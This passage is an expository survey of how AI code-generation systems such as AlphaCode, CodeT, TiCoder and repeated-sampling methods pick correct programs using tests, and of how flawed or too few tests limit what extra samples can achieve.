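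Human solutions also helped with the filtering. About a quarter of the validation problems accept more than one correct output, so a correct program might not print the one in the example. For these problems, Li and colleagues replaced the example's output with the one that most human solutions gave. Contestants did not have that information during the contest. The replacement affected about five of the problems AlphaCode solved in the ten contests, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it gave AlphaCode a slight advantage.

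In the blog post *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called AlphaCode "absolutely astounding" and thought it would be a huge deal if programming could be reduced to writing some examples and a little English. One reader replied that AlphaCode showed none of the judgement such work requires, because people had already exercised that judgement when they wrote the examples. Aaronson agreed with another reader that finding out what a customer wants is a large part of software development and probably harder for AI.

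The reader's point about judgement is fair, but whether that judgement is worth the effort depends on how many people use the result. A contest setter writes one statement and one set of tests for thousands of contestants. Someone who wants a single program would have to do the same work for one use, and might find it quicker to write 606 characters of code.

### Repairing the tests that kept the score

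Li and colleagues needed held-out tests to measure progress without entering live contests, but the ones they could collect were poor. Codeforces doesn't show tests in full if they are longer than about 400 characters, so the hardest tests were often missing. The researchers read one accepted program for each of 50 problems that a small model had apparently solved. Of these programs, which had all passed the original tests, 62% were wrong.

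They made new tests by altering existing inputs, for instance by adding one to a number or swapping letters. These inputs had no recorded correct outputs, so they ran 30 known correct solutions on each one and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They also dropped validation and test problems that had fewer than five held-out tests, or whose tests all had the same answer, since a program that always prints "YES" could pass if that were the answer. The average number of tests per problem rose from 12 to 204, and in a new check of 50 programs the false positives fell to 4%.

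The 30 solutions worked as a reference implementation, like the original program in STOKE. This was possible because thousands of people had already solved the same problems. A user asking for something new has no correct solutions to consult, and a user who already had some would have little need for AlphaCode.

Even after the repair, a further 42% of the checked programs gave right answers but were too slow for the contest's time limits, like the program that finds a median by trying every ordering. The 34.2% solve rate is therefore probably too high. The contest rankings don't have this problem because they came from the real Codeforces judge.

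The other weakness, discovered later, is that the tests reject some correct programs, which the 4% figure doesn't count. Wang and colleagues checked the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests, the dataset that DeepMind released, and found that only 67.1% of the inputs obeyed the rules of their problems. Correct programs don't have to handle forbidden inputs properly, so thirty of them can agree on an output while another crashes and fails the test. Of 10,166 problems with enough human submissions to study, more than 4,000 had tests that rejected nearly all the correct submissions. Wang and colleagues blame both the invalid inputs and the lack of special checks for problems with several right answers.

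Most of those problems are in the training set, so this doesn't contradict the 4% figure, which is for the validation problems. But there are thousands of problems on which a model trained to pass these tests could almost never succeed, however good its programs were. Researchers were still rebuilding the tests in January 2026, when *CodeContests-O* (2026) described a method that repeatedly revises them using human solutions known to be right or wrong.

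### Would longer programs need impossibly many samples?

In February 2022, Davis called AlphaCode astonishing but compared it to well-trained monkeys typing *Hamlet*. Davis also argued that without the examples, most human contestants could still succeed with a little more work, while AlphaCode's success rate would fall by a factor of about 100. That factor is close to the bounds of 68 and 137, but those bounds limit how much the share of correct samples can improve, and the number of problems solved need not fall as far. In Codex's results on APPS, a factor of 100 or more appears only on the hardest problems.

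Davis also expected the number of samples to grow exponentially with the length of the program. AlphaCode needed a million samples per problem to solve about a third of problems with solutions of around 20 lines. Davis pointed out that second-year students are commonly assigned programs of 200 lines. If each 20 lines independently multiplies the number of samples by a million, a 200-line program needs (10^6)^10 = 10^60 samples, which no computer could ever draw. Davis said that only an experiment could settle whether the growth was exponential.

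There was already some evidence for this. Chen and colleagues had asked Codex to chain simple text operations, such as making the text lower-case and then removing every third character. Each extra operation cut the success rate by a factor of two or three. At that rate, ten more operations would cut it by a factor of about 1,000 to 59,000. Aaronson passed on a colleague's comparison of AlphaCode to a quantum computer without error correction, which has to repeat a calculation more times the longer the calculation is.

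In December 2023, Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* described a successor built on Gemini Pro, a much stronger language model. AlphaCode 2 needed about 100 samples to match AlphaCode's results with a million. With a million samples, it solved 43% of 77 recent contest problems, compared with 25% for AlphaCode, and ranked at about the 85th percentile of contestants.

This is strong evidence against treating a million samples as a fixed requirement for 20 lines. By Davis's rule, 100 samples for 20 lines would mean 100^10, or 10^20, for 200 lines. Better training would then have cut the number of samples for 200 lines by a factor of 10^40, but the task would still be out of reach. AlphaCode 2 shows that the growth rate can fall a long way, but not that the growth isn't exponential, because Google DeepMind tested it on the same kind of contest problem and not on longer programs.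 Error correction would be another way to reduce the number of samples, because a model that can test and repair a program as it goes doesn't have to get it right in one attempt. OpenAI's o1-ioi and o3 worked more in this way in 2025.

AlphaCode 2 still depends on examples. It filters its samples on at least one per problem, which removes about 95% of them. With 5% passing, filtering can raise the share of correct samples at most 20-fold, compared with 137-fold for AlphaCode across all problems, though the two systems faced different problems. The model contributed more before any test ran. It had learned from about 30 million human code samples, and a second trained model scored the candidates within each cluster, so much of the new precision came from people who had solved earlier contest problems. Google DeepMind doesn't separate the effects of the stronger model, the extra data and the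 scoring, but says that the system "relies heavily" on being able to filter out obviously bad code and that it was too expensive to run at scale.

People could still improve the results by specifying more of what they wanted. When human programmers gave AlphaCode 2 additional properties to filter by, it rose from the 85th percentile to above the 90th. Google DeepMind doesn't say what the properties were, how many there were, or how long they took to write, so readers can't compare that effort with solving the problems by hand. If the properties were used only for filtering, as the description suggests, the extra correct programs were already among the million samples, and AlphaCode 2 needed a person's help to find them.

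## From 2022: tests written by the model itself

AlphaCode's second model could generate test inputs but not the correct outputs, so the filtering step that removed the most programs still depended on examples written by people. Most people who ask for a function don't supply any. In 2022 a group at Microsoft tried having one model write both the programs and the tests, including the expected outputs. If those tests were good enough, extra computing time could make up for the precision missing from users' requests.

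### Choosing programs by the tests they pass

In *CODET*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prompt the model to write tests. The prompt contains the function's name and description with an empty body, then a comment about checking the function and the word "assert", which begins a test in Python. The model continues with an input and an expected output. For each HumanEval problem, their method, CodeT, samples 100 programs and up to 500 tests. The researchers removed the worked examples from the problem descriptions so that the model couldn't copy them.

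Some of these tests are wrong, so CodeT can't simply discard every program that fails one. It does this instead:

1. It runs every program on every test.
2. It puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into one group.
3. It multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass.
4. It returns any program from the group with the highest score.

Suppose a model writes five programs and four tests for the request to "return the middle value of a list".

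| Program | [3, 1, 2] gives 2 | [2, 9, 1] gives 2 | [1, 2, 3, 10] gives 2.5 | [5, 1, 4, 8] gives 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: median, averaging the middle two | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| B: the same, written differently | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| C: median, taking the lower | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| D: last element | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| E: mean | pass | fail | fail | fail |

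A and B score 2 × 3 = 6, and C scores 1 × 3 = 3. D and E do different things, but no test separates them, so they form a group that scores 2 × 1 = 2. CodeT returns A or B. Chen and colleagues used the square root of the number of programs in their experiments, because they thought that passing more tests was better evidence than having more copies. The scores then become about 4.2, 3 and 1.4, and the ranking stays the same.

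With the strongest Codex model of the time, CodeT chose a correct program for 65.8% of HumanEval problems, compared with 47.0% for a single attempt and 55.1% for AlphaCode's clustering. Ranking groups by both their programs and their tests did better than ranking them by programs alone (55.9%) or tests alone (58.4%).

A large number of programs that behave the same way can outweigh errors in the tests. One problem asks whether every number in a list is below a threshold. A group of 30 programs mishandled numbers equal to the threshold but passed 226 of the model's tests, while the group of 61 correct programs passed only 218. CodeT still chose a correct program because the correct group was about twice as large.

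On contest problems, examples written by people were much more useful than the model's tests. With an example in the prompt, a single attempt solved 1.0% of the CodeContests problems and CodeT solved 3.2%. Filtering programs by the examples alone solved 9.9%, and applying CodeT after that filter solved 9.6%. Chen and colleagues blame the poor quality of the generated tests. For a hard problem, working out a test's correct output can be as difficult as writing the program.

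On HumanEval, putting the original examples back into the descriptions raised CodeT's success rate from 65.8% to 74.8%, but raised the success rate of a single attempt only from 47.0% to 47.6%. The model could now copy correct tests from the description, so part of CodeT's gain came from the people who wrote the examples.

### What agreement measures

Like AlphaCode's clustering, CodeT assumes that wrong programs rarely agree. That is reasonable for mistakes such as D and E. But C is the program a shoe seller would want, since the middle size has to be one that exists. CodeT still returns A or B, because averaging is the most common interpretation of the request among the model's samples.

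The model's tests contained a sign that the request was ambiguous. They gave the median as 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 10] and 4 for [5, 1, 4, 8], and no ordinary definition produces both. CodeT's scoring treats such a conflict as noise, though it might be a reason to ask the user.

With a weaker Codex model, CodeT ranked a wrong program first on 53 of HumanEval's 164 problems even though a correct one was among the samples. Chen and colleagues attribute about 20% of these failures to problems such as ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the description. One description asks for the sum of the "first index value, last index value" of a list, meaning only those two numbers, but the top-ranked group of programs added up every number from the first to the last.

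A model's programs can also share a mistake when the request is clear. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, give a problem about replacing question marks in a string with letters so that the letters of a second string appear in it in order. About 7% of GPT-4o's programs were right, but 23% were wrong in the same way. GPT-4o also wrote general rules for checking the output, but 73% of them were too loose to reject this common mistake.

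Using several models doesn't necessarily help. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) found that choosing programs by consensus among different models consistently failed, because the models often made the same mistakes. The paper calls this the "popularity trap".

Dai and colleagues try to reduce shared mistakes by also giving the model a related problem that needs a different method. For the string problem, one such task is to take a filled-in string and find the second strings that could have produced it. The method favors a program for the original problem if it is consistent with an independently written program for the reverse task. A mistake in one program is unlikely to match a mistake in the other exactly. This raised the probability of choosing a correct program by 16% over methods such as generated tests. It would probably help less with the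 middle-value problem, because the model could wrongly use the average in both programs, which would then be perfectly consistent.

Adding more tests has a similar limit. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied tests made by running a correct program on random inputs. Such tests tend to catch the same mistakes, so *n* of them are equivalent to only about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent tests, where *ρ* is the average correlation between them. If *ρ* is 0.1, a thousand tests are equivalent to about ten independent ones. If each test has a 20% chance of exposing a certain bug, the chance of finding it would never rise much above 89%, however many tests were run.

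### A false sentence in the request

A false statement in a user's request can also cause errors in both the programs and the tests. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a false sentence to coding problems. For two of the three benchmarks, it guaranteed that the input list was already sorted, and for the third, it gave a false limit on the input's size. They left the task and its held-out tests unchanged. A model then wrote 64 programs for each problem, and a verifier, normally given the same false sentence, wrote tests to choose among them. For comparison, they also tried the original request and one with a harmless extra sentence.

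The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, on a version of HumanEval with more tests.

| | Original request | With the false sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First program correct | 83.7% | 69.4% |
| Selected program correct | 85.8% | 72.0% |
| At least one of 64 correct | 90.5% | 84.0% |
| Correct program available but wrong one selected | 4.7% | 12.0% |

He and colleagues call the outcome in the last row the verification trap. The false sentence made it more common in all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.3 percentage points overall. This happened because the model, having been told that lists were sorted, wrote fewer tests that could expose a program relying on that claim. On the original problems, 40.6% of its list tests used an unsorted list, compared with 21.8% when the false sentence was added. The harmless sentence made almost no difference.

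He and colleagues kept the same programs, which a smaller Qwen model had written with the false sentence in its prompt, and removed the sentence only from the verifier's prompt. When a correct program was available, the rate of wrong selections fell by 2.9 points with the smaller Qwen model as verifier, 7.9 with the larger one and 4.3 with GPT-4o-mini. When the false sentence stayed in the verifier's prompt, using 30 tests instead of five made no difference on this benchmark.

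This is good evidence about the cause but less useful as a remedy, because a user who knew which sentence was false would delete it. He and his colleagues also tried a method that doesn't require the user to know this. On problems where the trap looked likely, they told the model to write extra programs without relying on convenient assumptions. Choosing among these with the original tests improved the success rate by only 0.7 points. Adding an "auditor", a model that reads each program and looks for unjustified assumptions, improved it by 4.7 points. In a separate comparison, most of the auditor's benefit remained even when its own prompt contained the false sentence.

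Little is lost by ignoring the sentence here, since a program that handles unsorted lists also handles sorted ones. There is no similarly safe choice between the averaging median and the lower one. The models were also small or old by late 2026, and the request contained a false statement, so a program that relied on it was partly following instructions. On one benchmark, the problem was smaller in larger Qwen models but didn't disappear.

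Coding agents often write their own tests, but these may do little to improve the final program. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents trying to fix 500 real software issues. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them for 83.6% and solved 74.4%. Prompting four models to write more or fewer test files changed the number of issues solved by at most 13, which was not statistically significant, though the agents didn't always comply. The test files printed values more often than they checked them, so many were probably meant to show what the program was doing rather than to test whether it was correct.

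### Searching for inputs that cause disagreement

AlphaCode's approach avoids wrong expected outputs by using only inputs and taking a vote over the programs' answers. However, random inputs rarely trigger the unusual cases where programs differ. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, found that on one contest benchmark, voting on 16 inputs from the official tests worked much better than voting on 64 random ones.

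A model was trained to search for inputs that reveal differences between candidate programs. It receives a problem and two candidates, runs them, analyzes the results and writes a small program that generates an input. During training it scored 1 if the input was valid and made the two candidates disagree, 0 if they agreed, and −1 if the input broke the rules of the problem. The search doesn't require knowing the right answer. Afterwards, all the candidates run on the inputs it has found. For each input, every program with the most common output gets a vote, and the program with the most votes wins.

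The table gives success rates when each method picks one of 64 programs written by a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The execution-based methods had 512 inputs or tests per problem.

| Contest benchmark | Random pick | CodeT | Voting on random inputs | Voting on searched inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 75.4% | 80.4% | 82.2% | 84.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 74.7% | 79.2% | 78.9% | 82.9% |
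| OJBench | 37.1% | 40.6% | 44.2% | 48.6% |
| ICPC-Eval | 23.6% | 27.4% | 29.7% | 31.2% |
| CodeForces | 39.7% | 46.9% | 45.4% | 50.9% |

The search added between 1.5 and 5.5 points over random inputs. Using computing power on tests therefore helped, even with a searching model of only 30 billion parameters. But the majority vote still determines which answer counts as right. Given programs A and C, a good searcher would quickly find the input [1, 2, 3, 10], and the majority would then choose 2.5.

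The searched inputs also exposed mistakes in the benchmarks. In one problem, a program must repeatedly remove two neighbouring numbers from a list and maximise the total of their differences. Two programs had passed every test in the benchmark, but on [98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96] one returned 159 and the other 167. The rules allow 159, while the other program got 167 by pairing numbers that weren't neighbours, so the benchmark had accepted a wrong program.

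That is a single case, but the 2025 study of random tests suggests that such false positives were common. In that study, the judge on LeetCode, an interview-practice site, found errors in 20% of models' programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones, though all of them had passed LiveCodeBench's tests.

### Letting the user settle the disagreement

TiCoder, which dates from about the same time as CodeT, has the user approve or reject tests written by the model. It runs the candidate programs on each proposed test and prefers the test that splits them most evenly, so that either reply removes many of them (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, 2024).

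All five programs in the table pass the test on [3, 1, 2], so asking the user about it would remove none of them if the test is right. The tests on [2, 9, 1] and [1, 2, 3, 10] each split the programs three to two. Suppose TiCoder asks the shoe seller whether [1, 2, 3, 10] should give 2.5. The seller says no, which removes A and B. TiCoder then asks whether [2, 9, 1] should give 2, and the seller says yes, which removes D and E. That leaves only C, the program the seller wanted. With the same programs and tests, CodeT would have returned A or B.

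In the user study by Fakhoury and colleagues, most of the 15 participants were PhD students, although Lahiri calls them all professional developers. Each person did three short tasks, each with five candidate programs, one of them correct. With one assistant, the person saw all five programs. With another, the person first judged whether two proposed tests were right, and with a third, the person saw only the tests' inputs and supplied the outputs. The last two assistants removed programs that didn't fit the person's replies.

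| | All five programs | Approve or reject tests | Supply the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the programs correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental effort, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The only statistically significant improvement in accuracy was from 40% to 84%. Both kinds of question significantly reduced mental effort, but the differences in time could be due to chance. Answering the questions didn't seem to slow people down.

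People did better at approving an answer than at supplying one, which supports the view that recognising a good result is easier than specifying it. One task asks for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. When TiCoder proposed 0 for [1, 2, 4, 6], everybody accepted it. When people had to supply the answer themselves, half wrote 3. Some of them might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had proposed it, but the study didn't test this. A wrong reply removes every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues think users must be able to skip a question.

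On larger benchmarks, a reference implementation that always answered correctly replaced the user. GPT-4's score on HumanEval rose from 60.7% to 76.1% after one yes-or-no answer and to 79.5% after five. Putting all of the benchmark's own tests into the prompt as instructions, without using them to filter programs, helped less than one well-chosen question. It gave 70.4%, since the model could still write a program that failed the tests.

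Real users would do worse than this perfect one, but their replies contain information that the model's tests lack. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), the original TiCoder paper, reports that TiCoder overtook CodeT after one user reply on one benchmark and after two on HumanEval. The first test TiCoder proposed matched the intended behaviour on only 73% of HumanEval problems, so a user would often have had something to correct.

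TiCoder saves people from thinking up revealing inputs and writing tests for them, but they still have to know what the program should do. That can be hard even for a single input. Fakhoury and colleagues give the example of being asked for the hundredth prime number. TiCoder also favours questions on which its candidate programs differ, so if they all average the middle two numbers, it won't favour a question about a list of four.

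A user could cover many inputs at once by approving a general rule, but rules are harder to judge than examples. Lahiri describes a model-written specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required the result to contain only elements found in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", though a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

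## 2024: what more samples buy when the tests are imperfect

DeepMind trained AlphaCode's models for contests. By 2024, anyone could download a general-purpose language model and run it thousands of times on one problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how well such repeated sampling alone could work. The title refers to the monkeys who would eventually type Shakespeare, to which Davis had compared AlphaCode.

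### Ten thousand samples per problem

Gemma-2B, a very small model from Google, solved 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one sample each. With 10,000 samples each, it produced at least one correct program for 7.1% of them. Most other models improved similarly. The exceptions were the Pythia models, which solved no CodeContests problems even with 10,000 samples each, perhaps because their training data contained little code. The logarithm of pass@*k* was often close to *a* × *k*^*b*, where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model and task. Each tenfold increase in samples tended to add a similar number of percentage points, much as it had for AlphaCode.

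The result that drew most attention was on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from software projects on GitHub. An attempt here is a whole session in which the model looks through the project and edits a file. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Repetition could also be cheap:

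| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

But these are pass@*k* figures, which means the benchmark's own tests were used to select the correct program, and a developer with a new bug doesn't usually have such tests. Brown and colleagues also tried mathematics problems, which had no tests to run. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried three ways of choosing an answer, based on majority votes and a model's scores, and the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

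Brown and colleagues also gave two warnings about the tests they did have. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues, the tests were *flaky*, meaning they could pass a program on one run and fail it on the next. In two cases the cause was Python's sets, which have no fixed order. The official fix sorted the items, but some of the model's programs didn't, and passed only when the items happened to come out in the right order. Repeated sampling makes flakiness worse, because if a wrong program has a one in ten chance of passing, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of 50 such programs will pass. Flakiness seems to have mattered little in this study, since the results were similar when the flaky issues were excluded.

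The other warning was that tests can reject correct programs. For 35 of the 122 CodeContests test problems with known Python solutions, some of the supposedly correct solutions failed the tests. The causes were invalid test inputs and problems with several right answers, both of which Wang and colleagues later found across the whole dataset. On such a problem, a model has to keep sampling until it writes a correct program that also happens to print the expected output.

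### Eighty times as many tests

Neither warning says how often wrong programs pass ordinary, working tests. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, had already measured this for HumanEval. Their tool, EvalPlus, raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.1. It works as follows:

1. ChatGPT reads a correct solution to the problem and suggests about 30 difficult inputs.
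2. The tool makes about a thousand more by small changes, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list.
3. It discards inputs that break the problem's rules, which the researchers wrote out as checks for 83 of the 164 problems.
4. It runs the correct solution on the remaining inputs and uses its outputs as the right answers.

In one problem, a program must return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then turned the result into a set, which does not preserve order. It passed the original tests because Python happened to list the sets in those tests in ascending order. The new input, [6, 8, 1] for both lists, exposed the mistake.

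With the new tests, GPT-4's score for a single attempt fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT now beat it. Across the 26 models, pass@100 fell by as much as 28.9% of the original score, but stronger models lost much less. ChatGPT's pass@100 fell only from 94.0% to 91.1%, because its 100 attempts nearly always included a correct program.

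Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, 11% of the total, and rewrote them. One solution, which checked whether dates were valid, rejected 31 December 1999 because its author had left out a pair of brackets. None of the original tests had caught the error.

Liu and colleagues cut the 764 tests to about 16 per problem, mainly by keeping those that caught wrong programs from other models, and GPT-4 still scored 78.0%. When they instead chose about 11 tests so that every branch of the correct solution would run, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, only slightly below its original score. So a few tests aimed at mistakes that models really make can replace hundreds, but choosing them required the large suite and a correct solution.

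### Why more samples stop helping

Suppose a model writes a correct program 1% of the time, and every correct program passes the tests, as do 5% of incorrect ones. Out of 10,000 samples, 100 correct programs and 495 incorrect ones pass, so a program picked at random from those 595 has about a 17% chance of being correct. Out of a million samples, 59,500 pass, and the chance that a random one is correct is still about 17%.

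In general, if a sample is right with probability *p* and a wrong one passes with probability *f*, an accepted program is right with probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

This is the *c*/*s* from AlphaCode's filtering, with the share that passes written out, so again more samples help only by making it likelier that something passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of ending up with a right program after *N* samples. If *s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*f* is the share of samples that pass, it is (*p*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*). With *f* = 5%:

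| Chance that a sample is right | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | Unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 17% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 2% | 2% |

A hundred samples are enough to reach the ceiling in every row, and only better tests or a better model can raise it. For an accepted program to be right 90% of the time, the tests in the first row could let through about one in 36 wrong programs, but those in the last row only about one in 9,000. Tests therefore need to be strictest when right programs are rare, which is also when a huge search looks most attractive.

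Tests that reject correct programs lower the ceiling too. If the tests in the middle row also rejected half of the correct programs, as some CodeContests tests might, the ceiling would drop from 17% to 9%.

A proof checker with a full specification accepts no wrong programs, so *f* is zero and there is no ceiling. The formula assumes a random choice among accepted programs, but AlphaCode's clustering and TiCoder's questions to the user can both do better than random.

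### How many tests a search needs

Adding tests lowers *f*, and it is possible to work out how many are enough. Suppose each test input comes at random from the inputs the program will meet in real use, and somebody knows the right output. A program that is wrong on more than a share *e* of those inputs passes one test with probability less than 1 − *e*, and passes *m* tests with probability less than (1 − *e*)^*m*. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. So with *N* candidates, the chance that any program this bad passes every test is at most

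*N*(1 − *e*)^*m*

To keep this below a chosen risk *δ*, ln(*N*/*δ*)/*e* tests are enough, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table uses a risk of 5%.

| Candidates | Tests to rule out error rates above 1% | Tests to rule out error rates above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 9,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,680 | 16,800 |

The number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which helps large searches. At the 1% level, going from a thousand candidates to a million takes about 690 more tests.

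The argument comes from machine learning theory. *Occam's Razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987) proved that a method that can quickly find a nearly shortest rule consistent with its observations will also learn to predict new ones. The proof used here comes from a textbook chapter with the same title (Kearns and Vazirani, 1994), which gives it for rules instead of programs. Short rules are safer because there are fewer of them, so it is less likely that a bad one fits by luck.

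The proof requires the tests to be independent of the candidates. They are independent if a model writes a thousand programs without seeing the tests, but not if it reads the tests or keeps revising its program until they pass. *N* then has to count every program the model might have written. AlphaCode's median human solution had 606 characters. At seven bits per character, covering all programs up to that length would take about 294,000 tests at the 1% level. This is a worst case, and most of those programs are nonsense that no model would write, but the figure of 990 no longer applies. Kearns and Vazirani point out that a rule that stores all its examples in a table will always fit them, but nobody would expect it to predict anything. GenProg's patch overfitting was a milder case, since the tests that accepted its patches had also guided the search for them. The smaller numbers apply again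 if the candidates are checked with fresh tests that played no part in the search.

The guarantee also covers only typical use. A program that fails on one input in a thousand has about a 19% chance of passing 1,680 random tests. That failure may not matter much if the input is an empty list, but it matters a great deal if the input lets an attacker in, and attackers don't choose their inputs at random.

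Someone then has to supply 1,680 correct answers. A reference implementation can produce them in seconds, but few people would work them out by hand. With ten random tests and 200 candidates, we can say only, at a 5% risk of error, that no surviving program is wrong on more than about 56% of inputs. People choose tests more cleverly than at random, so we need to know how well about ten handwritten tests work.

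### When a wrong program costs something

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested this directly. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem from each of several models, accepted those that passed the original tests, and then judged them by the larger suite from Liu and colleagues. They did the same with 50 programs per problem on MBPP, another set of short Python exercises. Using separate tests for choosing and judging exposed wrong programs that had been accepted. Brown and colleagues had used the same tests for both on SWE-bench Lite, so a wrong program that passed would have counted as a success.

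A larger share of weaker models' accepted programs were wrong. For some of these models, an accepted program was less likely to be right than a single, unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o. No number of samples could close that gap as long as the choice among accepted programs was random. One accepted program, meant to return the positive numbers in a list, also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

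Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile programs. A simpler explanation, based on the ceiling formula, is that weaker models write fewer right programs, so wrong ones make up more of what passes. Iyengar later measured *f*, the chance that a wrong program passes, on the same HumanEval samples. It rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar calls this a replication, but *f* differs from the share of accepted programs that are wrong, and the two can move in opposite directions. Vicuna-7B is right about 10% of the time, so if all tasks were alike, about 88% of its accepted programs would be right. For a model that is right 85% of the time with *f* at 31%, the figure would be 95%. The stronger model is still the better choice, but its mistakes are harder to catch, probably because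 they affect fewer inputs.

Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They sampled up to *K* programs and stopped at the first that passed. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one lost a fixed penalty, and finding no program that passed scored 0. They treated computing time as free. With a penalty of 4, the best *K* was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to sample at all.

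This happens because the tasks that remain after several failures are mostly hard ones, even though each sample is drawn in the same way. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance that a sample is right, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests pass a quarter of wrong programs. Putting those figures into their equations gives the following chances for each attempt, assuming no earlier one has passed.

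| Attempt | Task is easy | A right program passes | A wrong program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 56% | 11% |
| Second | 17% | 26% | 19% |
| Third | 3% | 15% | 21% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, a second attempt is worth making but a third isn't. If it does twice as much harm, it's best to stop after the first.

The best number of attempts was often below ten in the experiments. For the Code Llama and Command models, though, the share of wrong programs rose much more slowly with *K*, and the best number was far higher when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. They also don't say what penalty is realistic. It would be small for a script whose output the user will check, and large for code that protects a payment system.

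### How much of this is just bad tests?

A defender of large searches could reply that HumanEval's tests are poor, and Stroebl and colleagues partly agree, saying that the effect comes largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks they kept (47%) and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks (40%), more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong, so the problem isn't rare. But better tests can fix it, and Liu and colleagues had already written many.

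Some of the errors may also have been matters of opinion. One program stopped with an error message when given an empty list, but the correct output in the larger suite was an empty list. The problem description was unclear here, as was the request for a middle value.

Results on contest problems support the defender. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs by Llama 3 and Gemma models on the public tests for CodeContests, and then on all the tests. For most problems, no wrong programs passed the public tests, though for a few, many did. The main obstacle was that the models never solved most of the problems, which calls for more samples or a stronger model. But these models were fairly weak. Iyengar found the same ordering of *f* among the three models tested as on HumanEval, where *f* rises with ability. If that pattern continues, the public tests would be less reliable for a better model.

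So there is a ceiling, and its height depends on the tests. Stroebl and colleagues used human-written tests, and they warn that in ordinary use there are often no tests at all. They left open what happens when a model writes the tests.

### Deciding where to spend the samples

In October 2026, Iyengar used the ceiling to develop SPLIT, a method for planning a search. A team first takes a small set of tasks with known answers and draws perhaps 32 samples for each. It uses these to estimate how often the model is right, how often the tests pass wrong programs and reject right ones, and how much these rates vary between tasks. SPLIT then predicts the success rate for each way of allocating the budget and picks the best.

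Extra samples help less when some tasks are much harder than others. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 27% correct per try on a set of mathematics questions. Ten tries solved 61% of the questions, compared with the 96% expected if all were equally hard, because the model almost never solved about a third of them. Adding a second model gives limited help, since different models tend to fail on the same problems.

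On seven benchmarks, some version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight. Each simple rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short of that plan on at least one benchmark. With real tests on CodeContests, though, SPLIT beat the strongest-model rule by only 0.32 points, which could be due to chance.

How strict a verifier should be also depends on the number of attempts. For one coding agent working on GitHub issues, a language model read each proposed fix and estimated the probability that it was correct. With only one attempt per issue, rejecting fixes rated below 50% cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the rejected fixes were correct and there were no others to replace them. The best plan was to accept every fix with one attempt, reject a few with two, and be stricter with four or more.

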